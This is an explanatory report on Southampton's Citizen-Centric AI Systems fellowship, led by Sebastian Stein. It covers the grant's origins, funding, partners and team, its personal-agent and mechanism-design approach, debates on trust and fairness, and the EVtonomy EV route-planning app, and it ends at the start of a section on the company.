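# The Citizen-Centric AI Systems fellowship at the University of Southampton

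## The award: its origin, money, duration, partners and team

Citizen-Centric AI Systems (CCAIS) is a computer science research programme at the University of Southampton in England. Sebastian Stein, a professor there, leads the programme and holds the Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship that funds it. The fellowship is a five-year UK government award intended to help promising AI researchers become world leaders in their field. The programme aims to develop AI that people have good reason to trust with decisions about their energy use, their journeys or their safety in a disaster. It uses "citizen" to mean anyone who uses an AI system or is directly affected by one, regardless of legal citizenship.

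When the award became public in November 2020, Stein criticised large AI systems for treating people as passive sources of data. He argued in the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI* that citizens "must be viewed as first-class agents at the centre of AI systems". He also described the difficulties of doing this. A system that gives personal advice may need private information, such as health data. People may misstate their needs to get more out of the system if they know it responds to what they tell it. The system's decisions also have to be fair and fit society's ethical values.

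Stein's approach relies on software agents, which are computer programs that make decisions and act for somebody without waiting for an instruction at each step. The University of Southampton's *Artificial intelligence re-imagined to tackle society's challenges with people at its heart* (2020), a fuller version of the announcement, sets out a plan in which each citizen has a personal agent that learns the person's preferences, keeps the data on the person's own device and uses it only in that person's interest. Many such agents, dealing with one another and with energy suppliers or transport companies, make up a multiagent system, in which several decision-makers, human or software, interact and may have incompatible goals.

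Mechanism design, the other main ingredient, is the study of rules and payments that lead self-interested participants to a good collective outcome. Suppose two drivers want the only available fast charger, and the slot is worth £5 to one and £3 to the other. If the charger goes to whoever reports the greater need, both have a reason to exaggerate. If instead the driver with the higher report gets the slot and pays the amount the other driver reported, neither gains by lying. The £3 driver can win only by reporting more than £5, and would then pay £5 for something worth £3. The £5 driver can't lower the price by reporting less, because the price depends only on the other driver's report. Real settings are more complicated, and CCAIS names limited information, uncertainty about what people want and constantly changing conditions as the particular difficulties. It plans to adjust incentives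 over time as the system learns.

### Stein's earlier research

Stein had worked on similar problems for more than a decade before the bid. He completed a PhD in multiagent systems at Southampton in 2008 and stayed on, becoming a lecturer in 2012 and an associate professor in 2018. His earlier work included precursors to each of the fellowship's application areas. According to *Dr Sebastian Stein*, an archived University of Southampton staff profile, he had used mechanism design to allocate electricity among charging cars when the local network cannot serve them all at once. He had also studied how to use the noisy reports that volunteers send in during disasters. His *CV* from about the time of the award lists four contracts with Toyota between 2014 and 2020, on electric vehicle charging, ridesharing and on-demand transport. He had also led a team that came second in a simulated disaster-rescue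 contest in 2010.

There was also defence and security work: three contracts with the arms company BAE Systems, a 2019 project on submarine control rooms for the government's defence laboratory, and software that detected departures from routine patterns of movement, made for a British intelligence agency. This work makes some of the fellowship's partners less surprising.

The fellowship was larger than the earlier grants Stein listed as leader, which were worth between $280,000 and $494,000. He was a co-investigator on the earlier grants he listed of more than £1 million. The fellowship also broadened his subject. His research centres on mechanism design and incentives, according to his CV, and the bid combined these with human-agent interaction and "responsible AI", meaning work on fairness, explanation and accountability.

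### From the 2017 review to fifteen fellowships

The scheme originated in a 2017 independent review, *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK*, by Wendy Hall, a professor of computer science at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who by 2020 was running AI at Facebook. They recommended a set of fellowships, according to the UK government's *£20 million boost for world class AI research could transform cancer treatment*, and ministers took up the idea in the AI Sector Deal, a package of support for the AI industry. The 2018 budget provided £46 million.

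That money funded several kinds of award with "Turing AI" in the name, which differed in size and purpose. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, ran the first round itself in 2019 and chose five Turing AI Fellows. The Acceleration Fellowships, including Stein's, came next and supported researchers who were still establishing themselves. The World-Leading Researcher Fellowships were for researchers already at the top of their field. UKRI's *Turing Artificial Intelligence World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* describes these much larger grants, of about £3 million to £5 million each, which are meant to build centres of excellence. The UK government's *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists ten holders: five from 2021, two from 2023 and three from 2024. An extra £20 million that Rishi Sunak announced as chancellor funded the last five.

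UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, was responsible for the Acceleration Fellowships. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that covers computer science, invited proposals and delivered the grants. Its partners were the Alan Turing Institute, the business department (BEIS) and a government unit called the Office for AI. After the awards, UKRI was to manage the fellows as a national group with the Office for AI and the institute. The partner department has since changed. UKRI's *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*, on a later round of the larger awards, lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology instead.

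EPSRC opened the competition in autumn 2019. It offered up to £18 million for 10 to 15 fellowships, according to the University of Cambridge's *Turing artificial intelligence acceleration fellowships* (2019). Each university could put forward no more than four people, so universities had to choose their candidates first. The University of Bath asked its academics to submit a one-page case by 12 December 2019, according to its *Turing Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Fellowship*, and EPSRC's deadline for outline proposals was 18 February 2020. Universities also had to send EPSRC a statement on how they had made their shortlisting inclusive.

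The outline was followed by a full proposal and then an interview. *Turing AI Fellowships Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), Vivienne Blackstone's guide for applicants, set out what EPSRC was looking for. Most of the research had to tackle "methodological and theoretical challenges in AI", so applying existing techniques to a new field was not enough. Practical impact was a secondary criterion. Candidates needed substantial research experience and leadership potential, which ruled out most early-career researchers, but those whom colleagues already considered world-leading were also unsuitable. EPSRC also considered the strength of the host university, and Blackstone advised that one without an established AI group might struggle to meet this criterion. That cannot have been a problem for Southampton, which claimed more than £50 million in machine intelligence funding over the previous ten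 years.

For the larger World-Leading Researcher awards, an expert panel sifted the outlines, outside reviewers assessed the full proposals by post, and a second panel interviewed the candidates (UKRI, 2021). EPSRC ran both schemes and the stages match, so Stein probably went through a very similar process.

Two of the call's rules are relevant to the later history of CCAIS. Applicants had to cost only the first two years in detail, and for years three to five could explain how they had reached the overall sum. According to Bath's summary of the call, fellows had to spend at least half their working hours on the fellowship, but no more than half by the final year, so that they could build up other projects. Taking on other grants during the fellowship was therefore in line with the funder's request.

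On 27 November 2020 UKRI announced fifteen fellows. Many of their projects concern methods or specific technologies, such as computing with light, designing molecules, or the mathematics of evolutionary algorithms. Stein's project is one of a smaller group about the relation between AI systems and the people who use them or are affected by their decisions. That group also includes Adrian Weller's project at Cambridge on trustworthy machine learning and Raul Santos-Rodriguez's at Bristol on how people give feedback to AI.

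### How much money, and until when

The university put Stein's fellowship at £1.4 million over five years. The government put the whole scheme at £20 million, or about £1.33 million for each of the fifteen fellows, so his award looks about average.

Both numbers are slightly uncertain. UKRI also reported "an additional £2.3 million" from a programme for the mathematical sciences, because some of the applications were so mathematical. If that was on top of the £20 million, the mean rises to about £1.49 million and Stein's award falls below it. But the original budget of £18 million plus the £2.3 million makes £20.3 million, which suggests that the £20 million already includes the mathematics money.

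The bigger puzzle is that Stein's CV lists the fellowship at £1.16 million. The most likely explanation is that British research councils work out the full economic cost of a project, including buildings and overheads, and usually pay 80% of it, with the university paying the rest. UKRI's *Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* applied this 80% rule in a later round of the larger awards. If the rule held for Stein too, a grant of £1.16 million implies a full cost of £1.45 million, which is close to the university's figure. Neither Stein nor the university has explained the gap, so this remains a guess. If it is right, the comparison with the mean changes again, because the £20 million is government money and the government's share of Stein's project would be about £170,000 less than the average per fellow.

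The grant's reference number is EP/V022067/1. *Citizen-Centric AI Systems* (Stein, 2022), a set of slides for an industry conference, gives the duration as 2021 to 2025, as does the CV. The hiring dates are consistent with this, since the first research post was due to start in about June 2021 and applications for a second, two-year post closed in June 2023.

Yet in November 2026 CCAIS still described itself on its website as "funded by a five-year UKRI Turing AI Acceleration Fellowship". The wording may be old, or UKRI may have extended the grant, as funders sometimes do when a project has lost time or has money left. The University of Southampton's *Citizen-Centric Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the official project page, lists publications from 2026 but gives no start date, end date or value. A paper from February 2026 credits the grant by number, but its research dates from 2024 and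 2025, and academics routinely publish after their funding ends. None of this settles whether the fellowship ended on schedule. The group did continue past the dates on Stein's slides, since three of its researchers presented work at a 2026 conference in Canada on buildings and energy.

### The partners

Every Acceleration Fellow had to work with organisations outside academia. By November 2020, these partners had pledged more than £10 million in cash and in kind across all fifteen projects, but UKRI published no breakdown by fellow. In-kind support could mean access to facilities, training or a temporary placement for a researcher. The university named nine partners for Stein and gave each of them a task.

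| Partner | What it is | Task announced in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| EA Technology | Company working on electricity networks | Smart charging for electric vehicles that takes drivers' incentives into account |
| Energy Systems Catapult | Innovation centre for home energy | The same charging work |
| Siemens Mobility | Transport technology company | Trusted on-demand transport |
| Connected Places Catapult | Innovation centre for cities and transport | The same transport work |
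| Thales | Technology and defence company | On-demand transport; uses in national security and policing |
| Dstl | The government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Disaster response based on citizens' reports; uses in national security and policing |
| Fawley Waterside | Planned new town on the coast near Southampton | Smart energy and transport in the local area |
| UTU Technologies | Company with Kenyan roots that works on online trust | Ways to share preferences and recommendations with trusted peers while keeping control of the data |
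| IBM Research | IBM's research organisation | Tools for explainability and fairness, for use in IBM's open-source software |

The disaster work with Dstl was the most specific of these. It was meant to gather reports from citizens to build up a picture of what is happening on the ground, track the spread of an infectious disease, or send guidance back to people. The plan for national security and policing, the most sensitive item on the list, got one sentence and no example of an application. A personal agent that guards its owner's data and acts only in the owner's interest is much harder to picture in a police investigation than in a car or a home, because the authorities may want the very data that the owner would keep back. The university did not say how such an agent would fit with police work. By November 2026 the group listed its application areas as energy, transport, buildings and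 disaster response, and none of the seventeen projects on its site had security or policing in the title.

CCAIS's *Our partners* page lists a tenth partner, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which matches the ten industrial partners on Stein's 2022 slides. The 2023 job advertisement mentions Yunex Traffic, a traffic technology company that neither the 2020 announcement nor the partners page lists. The university promised in the project's first job advertisement that partners would meet the new researcher regularly, write joint papers and perhaps host secondments.

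### The team and its other grants

In November 2026 CCAIS listed 24 current members, including Stein. Four are academics listed as collaborators. Enrico Gerding works on mechanism design and privacy, Stephanie Gauthier on energy and thermal comfort in buildings, Jennifer Williams on AI for audio, and Vahid Yazdanpanah on ridesharing and on how to assign responsibility when people and AI systems make decisions together. The group also has six postdoctoral researchers, including Jan Buermann (incentives and fair allocation), Sarah Kiden (trustworthy AI) and Zhaoxing Li (explainability), and one visiting researcher, Wen Gu.

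The seven PhD students study subjects including electric vehicle charging (Fariba Dehghan and Yixuan Li), the rules for matching children to schools (Andrew Poile) and the sharing of resources in green data centres (Kiarash Kianian). Five research engineers and assistants do much of the more applied work. For example, Alexandry Augustin works on routes for electric vehicles and Lim Eu Jin on language models for the smart home. The site also lists four PhD graduates and nineteen other former members. Elnaz Shafipour, a former postdoctoral researcher on the project, now runs EVtonomy, a company that grew out of it.

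CCAIS has become the name for almost everything Stein's group does, regardless of who funds it, so this list doesn't show whom the fellowship paid. For example, the site lists Sukankana Chakraborty, Jack Dymond, Greg Sewell and Alexander Masterman as graduates or former members, but Stein's CV already listed them as his PhD students at about the time of the award.

Two posts certainly belong to the fellowship, because their advertisements name it as the source of the salary. *Job*, a University of Southampton advertisement that closed on 11 April 2021, offered £30,942 to £33,797 a year for 36 months to a researcher who would design algorithms for learning users' preferences. The methods included preference elicitation (finding out what a person wants by asking questions, ideally very few) and inverse reinforcement learning (working out a person's goals by watching what they do). The researcher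 would test the results on real data and in trials with users. *Research Fellow*, a 2023 advertisement from CCAIS, offered a salary of £34,314 to £38,474 for 24 months of work on explaining complex AI systems to non-experts. Both posts closely match aims in the 2020 announcement.

The fellowship overlaps with other funded work, most of all with FEVER (Future Electric Vehicle Energy Networks supporting Renewables), a separate EPSRC grant (EP/W005883/1). Stein is a co-investigator on FEVER, and CCAIS's *Professor Sebastian Stein* describes his part as applying AI to the design of off-grid charging stations. The CCAIS site lists FEVER among its projects, and George Hutchinson, one of the research assistants, worked on a chatbot that explains it. The fellowship, FEVER or both may therefore have funded any given result on electric vehicles from this group.

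The second is Responsible AI UK (EP/Y009800/1), a £31 million programme across 28 universities, according to the University of Southampton's *Research Fellow in Responsible AI Translation* (2026). It is more than twenty times the size of Stein's award. Kiden holds a position in both programmes. In *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) thank the fellowship, FEVER and Responsible AI UK for a single series of workshops with members of the public, but do not say which paid for what.

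## What "citizen-centric" means: the design set out from 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Stein complained that large AI systems treat people as passive sources of data. In *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems*, Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023) argue that research in Stein's own field, on game theory, negotiation and incentives, also marginalises end users. It either treats them as suppliers of data or assumes that each is a "simple rational decision maker" who knows exactly what they want and always acts on it.

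Their six-page paper appeared in the "blue sky ideas" track of an international conference on autonomous agents. It presents a design and a list of open problems, but no experiment or working system. The main aims had changed little since the announcement, in which the University of Southampton promised techniques that would learn people's preferences, encourage socially beneficial behaviour, make fair choices and explain them. By 2022, Stein had given these four aims their present names: citizen-aware, citizen-beneficial, citizen-sensitive and citizen-auditable.

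Stein and Yazdanpanah chose the word "citizen" because it includes people without expertise and because they want to stress the "democratic nature" of the systems they have in mind. Their definition also covers people "directly affected" by a system, so a pedestrian counts as a citizen of a driverless taxi service even without ever having booked a ride. However, the personal agents in the paper's examples all act for people who want a service.

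The paper classes the approach as a branch of human-centred AI, which designs systems around the people who use them. It particularly emphasises non-experts, two-way feedback and continual user involvement, though many designers of human-centred AI would say they already do all this. The more substantial difference is that a citizen-centric system has to reconcile the preferences of many people who may want incompatible things, and keep doing so as those preferences change.

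### One request through the architecture

One of the paper's examples is an agent that books an autonomous taxi to take its owner to work. In an invented version of this example, a commuter with a bad knee has to be at her desk by nine. Her calendar, past journeys and health records are stored on her phone or with a third party she trusts. The 2020 announcement mentioned only private devices, so allowing a third party slightly loosens the plan and means she has to rely on one more organisation.

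Her personal agent has access to these records. It has learned that she will wait ten minutes for a cheaper ride but can't walk far. It sends the taxi company a pick-up point, a deadline and a maximum walking distance, but not her diagnosis. Under the design, the company gets only data that is relevant to this transaction and that her privacy preferences allow. The company's algorithm then matches riders to cars and makes an offer, which the agent accepts or declines for her.

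If she installed the agent yesterday, it has no past journeys to learn from, which computer scientists call the cold-start problem. Stein and Yazdanpanah propose a preference aggregator, a third party that pools anonymised data from many citizens under transparent rules. They compare it to a data trust, a body that looks after data on other people's behalf. The new agent starts from commuters' general preferences and adjusts its estimates as it observes her. After the journey she can ask why the car came late, and correct the agent if it has misjudged her. Companies, charities and government bodies also receive explanations and give feedback on how the whole system behaves.

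Storing a passenger's data on her phone protects her less than it might seem to. A company that collects her from the same corner every weekday will soon know roughly where she lives and works, even if the rest of her data stays on the phone. The paper recommends encryption, meaningful consent and careful data management, but it does not work out how much a provider could infer from a long series of small disclosures.

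It also leaves open who would supply the agents, which matters to potential users. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK on agents for household energy. Most liked the idea, but there were doubts about agents from self-interested parties such as energy suppliers. At the start, all 12 preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. That is more cautious than the 2023 vision, in which the agent might control the heating and appliances itself.

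### The four requirements

A citizen-aware system fits its services to each person's preferences, needs and constraints while respecting their privacy. But the agent has very little data to learn from. A commuter makes perhaps forty journeys a month, and an agent that asked her about every one would soon annoy her. Stein and Yazdanpanah suggest carefully targeted questions, inverse reinforcement learning (inferring goals from behaviour) and discrete choice models, which use people's past choices to estimate how much weight they give to factors such as price and time. Agents could also pool what they have learned. Federated learning lets devices train a shared model without sharing the raw data, and differential privacy adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution. Stein and Yazdanpanah leave open how agents should decide what to exchange and with whom.

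A citizen-beneficial system must maximise its value to citizens and also encourage behaviour that is good for society. These aims can conflict, since the greenest hour to charge a car may be useless to its owner. The paper proposes tailoring incentives to the individual, because some people are motivated by money and others by recognition. For collective decisions, it proposes using computational social choice, the study of methods for combining many people's preferences, to find solutions that do more than follow the majority. In his 2022 slides, Stein asked how learning which incentives work interacts with strategic behaviour. A driver might turn down £2, for example, if they suspect that doing so will bring an offer of £4.

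Citizen-sensitive systems make fair, inclusive and equitable decisions. Stein and Yazdanpanah want numerical measures of fairness for each field, because people's sense of fairness depends on the setting. They suggest that people may regard fixed prices as fair in healthcare but accept transport prices that vary with supply. They single out how to set changing prices for AI services fairly as an unsolved problem, and expect that solving it will take social scientists and lawyers as well as computer scientists.

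The last requirement, citizen-auditable, covers explanation and control. An explanation should tell a non-expert what the system is for as well as how a component turned an input into an output, and people should then be able to change how the system behaves. CCAIS points out that most research on explanation and fairness deals with one decision at a time, while its own applications involve long sequences of decisions. For example, "Another rider was closer to the car" may be a good explanation of one refusal without showing that people on the edge of town wait longest every day.

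### The September 2022 workshop

Stein's group tested these ideas on outsiders before publishing them, at a one-day workshop in London on 28 September 2022 for its industrial partners and other interested organisations. The agenda, CCAIS's *Citizen Centric AI Systems Workshop* (2022), includes sessions on smart cities, energy and transport, and 75 minutes of discussion groups led by industry. People from 15 organisations took part, including companies, universities and government agencies.

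The 2023 paper lists four uses: cleaner transport, smart energy, voice and audio services, and recommendations from trusted social contacts. With audio, people could talk to their agents instead of typing, and a microphone could pick up clues about when to adjust the heating or book a taxi. The paper acknowledges that audio creates extra privacy and safety problems. Disaster response, which was prominent in 2020, is not on the list, although the paper mentions it elsewhere.

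The workshop also produced three "research opportunities":

- **From explainability to transparency.** Most software documentation is written by developers for other developers. Researchers should work out how an explanation of a program's accuracy and technical reliability differs from an account of how well it serves its purpose in a particular setting, which is what users need.
- **From robustness to resilience.** A robust system copes with failures that its designers anticipated, while a resilient one also recovers from those they did not. People will forgive a map that loses a restaurant, but not a similar lapse in healthcare. Researchers should therefore separate essential features from desirable ones in each field.
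- **From reliability to trustworthiness.** Computer scientists should work with social scientists and lawyers to find out which auditing tools and standards suit these systems, and how to keep trust in line with a system's behaviour as it changes.

These are sensible topics, though very broad. Stein and Yazdanpanah write that the workshop was meant to "validate the concept", but it is weak evidence for that because the guests included the project's own partners. The participants they describe also represented organisations rather than being members of the public. Stein and Yazdanpanah say they collected feedback from non-experts at other events, but give no details. Schneiders and colleagues, writing from the same group in 2026, argue that the public should be involved over the long term and warn against "participation washing", in which consultation is mostly for show.

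None of the three opportunities deals with people who misstate their needs, a worry that Stein had raised in 2020.

### Three drivers and one charger

The earlier example of two drivers and one charger showed how a payment rule can discourage exaggeration. Adding a third driver makes it easier to see why the rule works and what it misses. In this illustration, which does not come from CCAIS, Ann values the slot at £5, Ben at £3 and Cara at £2.

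If the slot is free and goes to whoever states the greatest need, all three exaggerate. The charger goes to whoever exaggerates most, and the operator learns nothing about who needed it. Making the winner pay their own bid helps, but the bidders then have to guess each other's bids. Ann would do best to bid just over Ben's £3, but she doesn't know what he will bid.

Under a second-price rule, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table compares a driver's honest bid with an inflated bid of £6, assuming the other two drivers bid honestly.

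| Driver | Value of the slot | Honest bid | Bid of £6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £5 | Wins, pays £3, gains £2 | Wins, pays £3, gains £2 |
| Ben | £3 | Loses the slot, pays nothing | Wins, pays £5, ends up £2 worse off |
| Cara | £2 | Loses the slot, pays nothing | Wins, pays £5, ends up £3 worse off |

The argument holds for any numbers, whether or not the other drivers bid honestly. Let v be the slot's value to a driver and p the highest rival bid. The driver's own bid can't change p, and winning gains the driver v − p. An honest bid wins exactly when this gain is positive. Bidding above v can only add wins that cost more than they are worth, and bidding below v can only lose slots worth more than their price.

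But the rule measures need in pounds. Suppose Cara is a care worker with a flat battery and a patient waiting, and can spare only £2. Her need may be the most urgent of the three, but the auction ranks it last. Elokda, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to money-based charging schemes in general in *Flexible Electric Vehicle Charging with Karma*, saying that such schemes respond to willingness to pay and overlook ability to pay.

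Their alternative is a token called karma that drivers can neither buy nor sell. Drivers at a charging station bid karma for each time slot, the highest bidders charge their cars and pay what they bid, and the system shares the payments equally among all users. Somebody who gives way today can therefore bid more tomorrow. In the team's simulations, drivers did better on average than when they were served in order of arrival or deadline. But because winners pay their own bids, the simple proof of honesty above no longer applies. The scheme also relies on drivers wanting to save tokens for later, and Cara would get the same share of the payments as everyone else even if she had an emergency every day.

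Repeating the cash auction causes problems too. If the three drivers compete every evening with the same values, Ann always wins and Cara never charges her car. Each evening's result is efficient, but few people would call the month as a whole fair. Ann and Ben could also collude. If Ben stays away, Ann pays £2 instead of £3, and they can share the £1 she saves.

The rule also assumes that bidders know what the slot is worth to them. In the citizen-centric design, a personal agent does the bidding. If Ann's agent wrongly puts her value at £2.50, Ben wins the slot for £2.50 even though nobody has lied. Mechanism design can remove the reason to lie, but it can't correct this kind of mistake.

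### Being trusted and deserving trust

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, so people sometimes trust someone who is dishonest or distrust someone who is honest. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) traces this distinction to philosophy and psychology, and CCAIS's *Vision* reflects it in the phrase "trusted (and trustworthy)". The 2023 paper is less careful when it describes the key challenge as ensuring that citizens see AI systems as trustworthy, since good marketing might achieve that without making the systems trustworthy. Elsewhere it gives a better answer, calling for audits of AI providers and saying that trustworthiness "needs to be calibrated", but it leaves the method to future research.

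In Fell's study, a language model wrote a description of each participant from a survey. In an interview, participants corrected the description, compared their agent's answers with their own on three energy questions, and could refine the agent where it got them wrong. Later, person and agent answered a new set of questions separately. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, but the separate answers ranged from almost complete disagreement for some participants to full agreement for others.

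The errors also had a pattern. Agents never chose the neutral option, and their answers were more alike than the people's. One question was about charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power is scarce. Whenever agent and owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against. The interviews had not covered car charging, and the agents tended to fall back on the benefits to the grid, while the owners worried about needing the car in a hurry. If an agent like this negotiated with an energy company, it would give away flexibility its owner wanted to keep, and many such agents might do so at once.

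Fell argues that taking part in the design can lead people to trust an agent too much. Participants were impressed after watching their agents improve on a handful of questions, and some changed their own views to match the agent's. The study was small and used a single model. People's opinions on unfamiliar topics also shift, so the later answers are not a fixed standard. Fell does not discuss CCAIS. Language models may be the source of the uniformity, and the 2023 design does not depend on them. But any agent can look good if its owner checks it on only a few cases.

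The agents' shared bias is a harder problem for the idea of citizens as auditors, because each participant saw only one agent and so could not have noticed it. Finding the bias requires comparing many agents, which is more difficult when the design keeps preference data on private devices.

*Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) makes the more radical objection that people can rely on an AI system but can properly trust only beings with agency, so "trustworthy AI" really means reliable AI. CCAIS could accept this without changing much of its research. Trust would then be a question about the organisations behind the systems, and Stein and Yazdanpanah already say that it matters who collects the data and whether people trust them.

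### Whose idea of fairness?

The paper says it is necessary to "co-define" measures of fairness, but doesn't say who should take part or what happens if they disagree. Social choice methods can combine people's preferences, but there are many of them, and choosing one involves deciding what is fair.

People are likely to disagree about fairness, because reasonable measures of it conflict. Suppose that 60 out of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 out of 100 in another. A lender who approves exactly those 90 people gives every reliable borrower the same chance, which satisfies a measure called equal opportunity. But the lender also approves one group twice as often as the other, which violates another measure, demographic parity. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) explained eight measures to 18 people with no background in AI, asked which they preferred for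 a credit-rating system, and then had them negotiate in teams. They conclude that their process helps people to express and negotiate their preferences. So lay people can take part in this kind of decision, at least in small groups with a good deal of help.

However, citizens who agree on a fairness measure at the start of a project may prefer a different one later. In *I think this is fair* (2025), lay participants sometimes changed their priorities as they thought more about fairness, and they wanted different measures for different characteristics.

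Stein and colleagues have offered partial answers since 2023. Kiden, Yazdanpanah and Stein suggested in 2024 that non-profit trusts could represent communities while government AI is being developed. In *Ethical Alignment in Citizen-Centric AI*, Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues consider a household whose members disagree about energy use. They propose that if the system can't find an action that is fair to everyone, it should tell the household and explain why. That seems right for a thermostat, but it wouldn't help an emergency service decide where to send its only ambulance. The problem was still open in 2026, when Yazdanpanah, Ajmeri and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the Fourth International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2026*, described trade-offs between people with conflicting aims as a central challenge that no single measure of success can capture.

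### How far users may adjust a system's ethics

In the 2023 paper, Stein and Yazdanpanah say that authorities should set the legal limits and users should decide how the system behaves within them. They call this "soft ethics", a term from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and contrast it with hard rules that authorities impose for safety.

Deshmukh and colleagues show what such a choice could look like in a home. A utilitarian energy agent would try to get the best result for the whole building. One modelled on the virtue of being eco-friendly would use renewable power first, and one that follows duties would apply fixed rules about weather, comfort and cost. The team does not judge between these outlooks, but wants people to see their choice reflected in the technology they use.

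This is attractive when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, but much less so when they fall on others, because plenty of selfish behaviour is legal. The law may also lag behind the technology, and the 2023 paper calls for new regulation to protect citizens. Deshmukh and colleagues reply that a system should combine the ethical preferences of everyone it affects, which fits the broad definition of a citizen. But their own example is a driverless car that must account for people's differing views about whose lives to save, and it combines only its passengers' preferences.

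## Electric vehicles, shared taxis and incentives: applied research from 2022 to 2024

Stein's group took the personal agent closer to a product than any other part of the 2023 design. The result, EVtonomy, is a web app that plans long trips in an electric car and chooses charging stops to suit the driver. Public chargers vary a lot in price and speed, so a driver who has to stop twice between Southampton and Edinburgh has many combinations of chargers to choose from. The best one depends on whether the driver is short of time or money.

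### The 2022 survey of drivers

The group began by asking drivers about their experiences. According to the University of Southampton's *New app to assist drivers of electric vehicles*, 1,278 people who had charged an electric car on a long journey took part between 19 April and 5 May 2022. Some answered online, and interviewers met others at rapid charging stations in Cobham, Fleet and Winchester, and at Fully Charged LIVE, an event in Farnborough. Shafipour Yourdshahi and Stein's *Electric Vehicle Charging on Long Journeys* (2022), a four-page policy brief, came out that June.

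Over a third of the drivers were unhappy with charging on long trips, according to CCAIS's *EVtonomy* project page. They also differed in what they wanted from a station, including price, speed and amenities such as restaurants, toilets and childcare. These differences matter more for the app than the dissatisfaction does, because if all drivers wanted the same thing, a single ranking of stations would be enough and nobody would need a personal agent.

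The "over a third" is not a national figure, because all the interview sites were in Surrey and Hampshire. People who go to an electric vehicle event are probably keener than most, while people at a rapid charger may have just queued for it, and it's hard to say which effect is larger. The survey also left out anyone who had never charged on a long journey, including people who haven't switched to an electric car. It therefore can't support the stronger claim on the project page that charging is the biggest obstacle to switching.

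### How EVtonomy chooses a route

In May 2024, Augustin, Shafipour and Stein presented the app at a conference on autonomous agents. Their three-page paper, *EVtonomy*, compares it with Zapmap, A Better Route Planner and Google Maps. Some of these let drivers choose between a few long stops and many short ones, but at the time none considered how much a driver wanted to spend on charging over the whole journey.

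The driver enters a start, a destination and the current battery level. From the battery level and the car's range, the software works out which stations the car can reach. It then gives each of them a score:

u = w_t x_t + w_c x_c

Here x_t is the driving time to the station plus the total charging time along the route, and x_c is the cost of charging at the station. The weights w_t and w_c, each between 0 and 1, express how much the driver cares about time and cost. After each stop the software repeats the calculation from the new location, until the car can reach its destination.

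In this formula, u measures a burden, so lower values are better, although Augustin and colleagues call it a "utility", a word economists use for something people want more of.

Trying every possible sequence of stops would take too long, so the app uses A*, a standard search algorithm from 1968. For each partial route, A* adds the score so far to an estimate of the score still to come, and it extends the route with the lowest total first. EVtonomy deliberately makes this estimate optimistic by assuming that all remaining charging will be at the lowest price and the highest speed. If the estimate is never higher than the true remaining score, A* can safely drop a route once its best case is worse than a complete route it has already found.

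As an invented example, take two routes with time and cost each scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Route | Time | Cost | Score for a driver in a hurry (w_t = 0.8, w_c = 0.2) | Score for a driver on a budget (w_t = 0.2, w_c = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | **0.32** | 0.68 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | **0.38** |

The driver in a hurry gets the fast, expensive route A, and the driver on a budget gets B. With equal weights, the two routes tie at 0.5. The scaling matters because if the software added minutes to pounds, the score for a journey of 300 minutes and £30 would depend almost entirely on time, even for a driver who had set equal weights. Augustin and colleagues don't explain how they put time and cost on a common scale.

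A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that many people would like. Suppose route C scores 0.5 on time and 0.55 on cost, making it faster than B and cheaper than A. No choice of weights makes it the winner. At equal weights it scores 0.525, just behind the other two, and any move away from equal weights helps A or B more than it helps C. The formula also cannot express a fixed limit, such as "no more than £25", even though the paper lists a maximum budget among the preferences that rival apps ignore.

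### Stated preferences and stored data

In the 2024 version, drivers state their own preferences when they first register, choosing a car and saying how much they care about cost and driving time. The University of Southampton's project page describes a more ambitious system, in which an algorithm "learns drivers' preferences to optimise future results", and CCAIS also describes an app that learns.

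The app demonstrated in the 2024 paper has a settings page but no learning step, though other work may well include learning. In 2022 Stein described the routing project as combining discrete choice models with reinforcement learning, in which software improves through feedback on its choices. The 2024 paper also cites separate work from 2023 on estimating drivers' preferences as they use the system.

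The example above shows why it is hard to learn drivers' preferences from their choices. A driver who is offered A and B and picks B shows only that they give cost at least as much weight as time. A more precise estimate takes more choices between different routes, and most people don't make many long trips. Asking drivers is quicker and lets them see and change the preferences the app uses, but few people know whether their weight on time is 0.6 or 0.8.

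In 2020 the University of Southampton promised agents that would keep personal data on private devices, and CCAIS still says that citizens should "manage and retain their own data". EVtonomy, however, is a website where each user registers with a username, email address and password so that the app can tailor later requests to them. For the conference, the team could run it on a public virtual machine (a rented or shared server) or on a laptop at the stand. Augustin and colleagues don't say where the app stores preferences and past searches, or for how long. They don't describe any storage on the driver's own device, so the paper gives no evidence that the app met the 2020 promise.

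The app also lacks most of the design's multiagent features. Each driver's agent plans alone, without negotiating with charging companies or considering other drivers' plans. The app could therefore send many drivers to the same cheap station on a bank holiday, where they would have to queue. The university hopes the app will reduce the need for new stations by making better use of the charging network, but that would require at least some knowledge of where other drivers are going. The 2024 version used a public register of 25,801 UK stations, and the team listed live charger status, waiting times and nearby facilities as future features.

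The paper reports no trial with drivers and no data on whether people liked the routes or whether the routes were cheaper or faster than Google Maps routes. That is normal for a three-page demonstration, but it leaves the app's main selling point untested.

### The company

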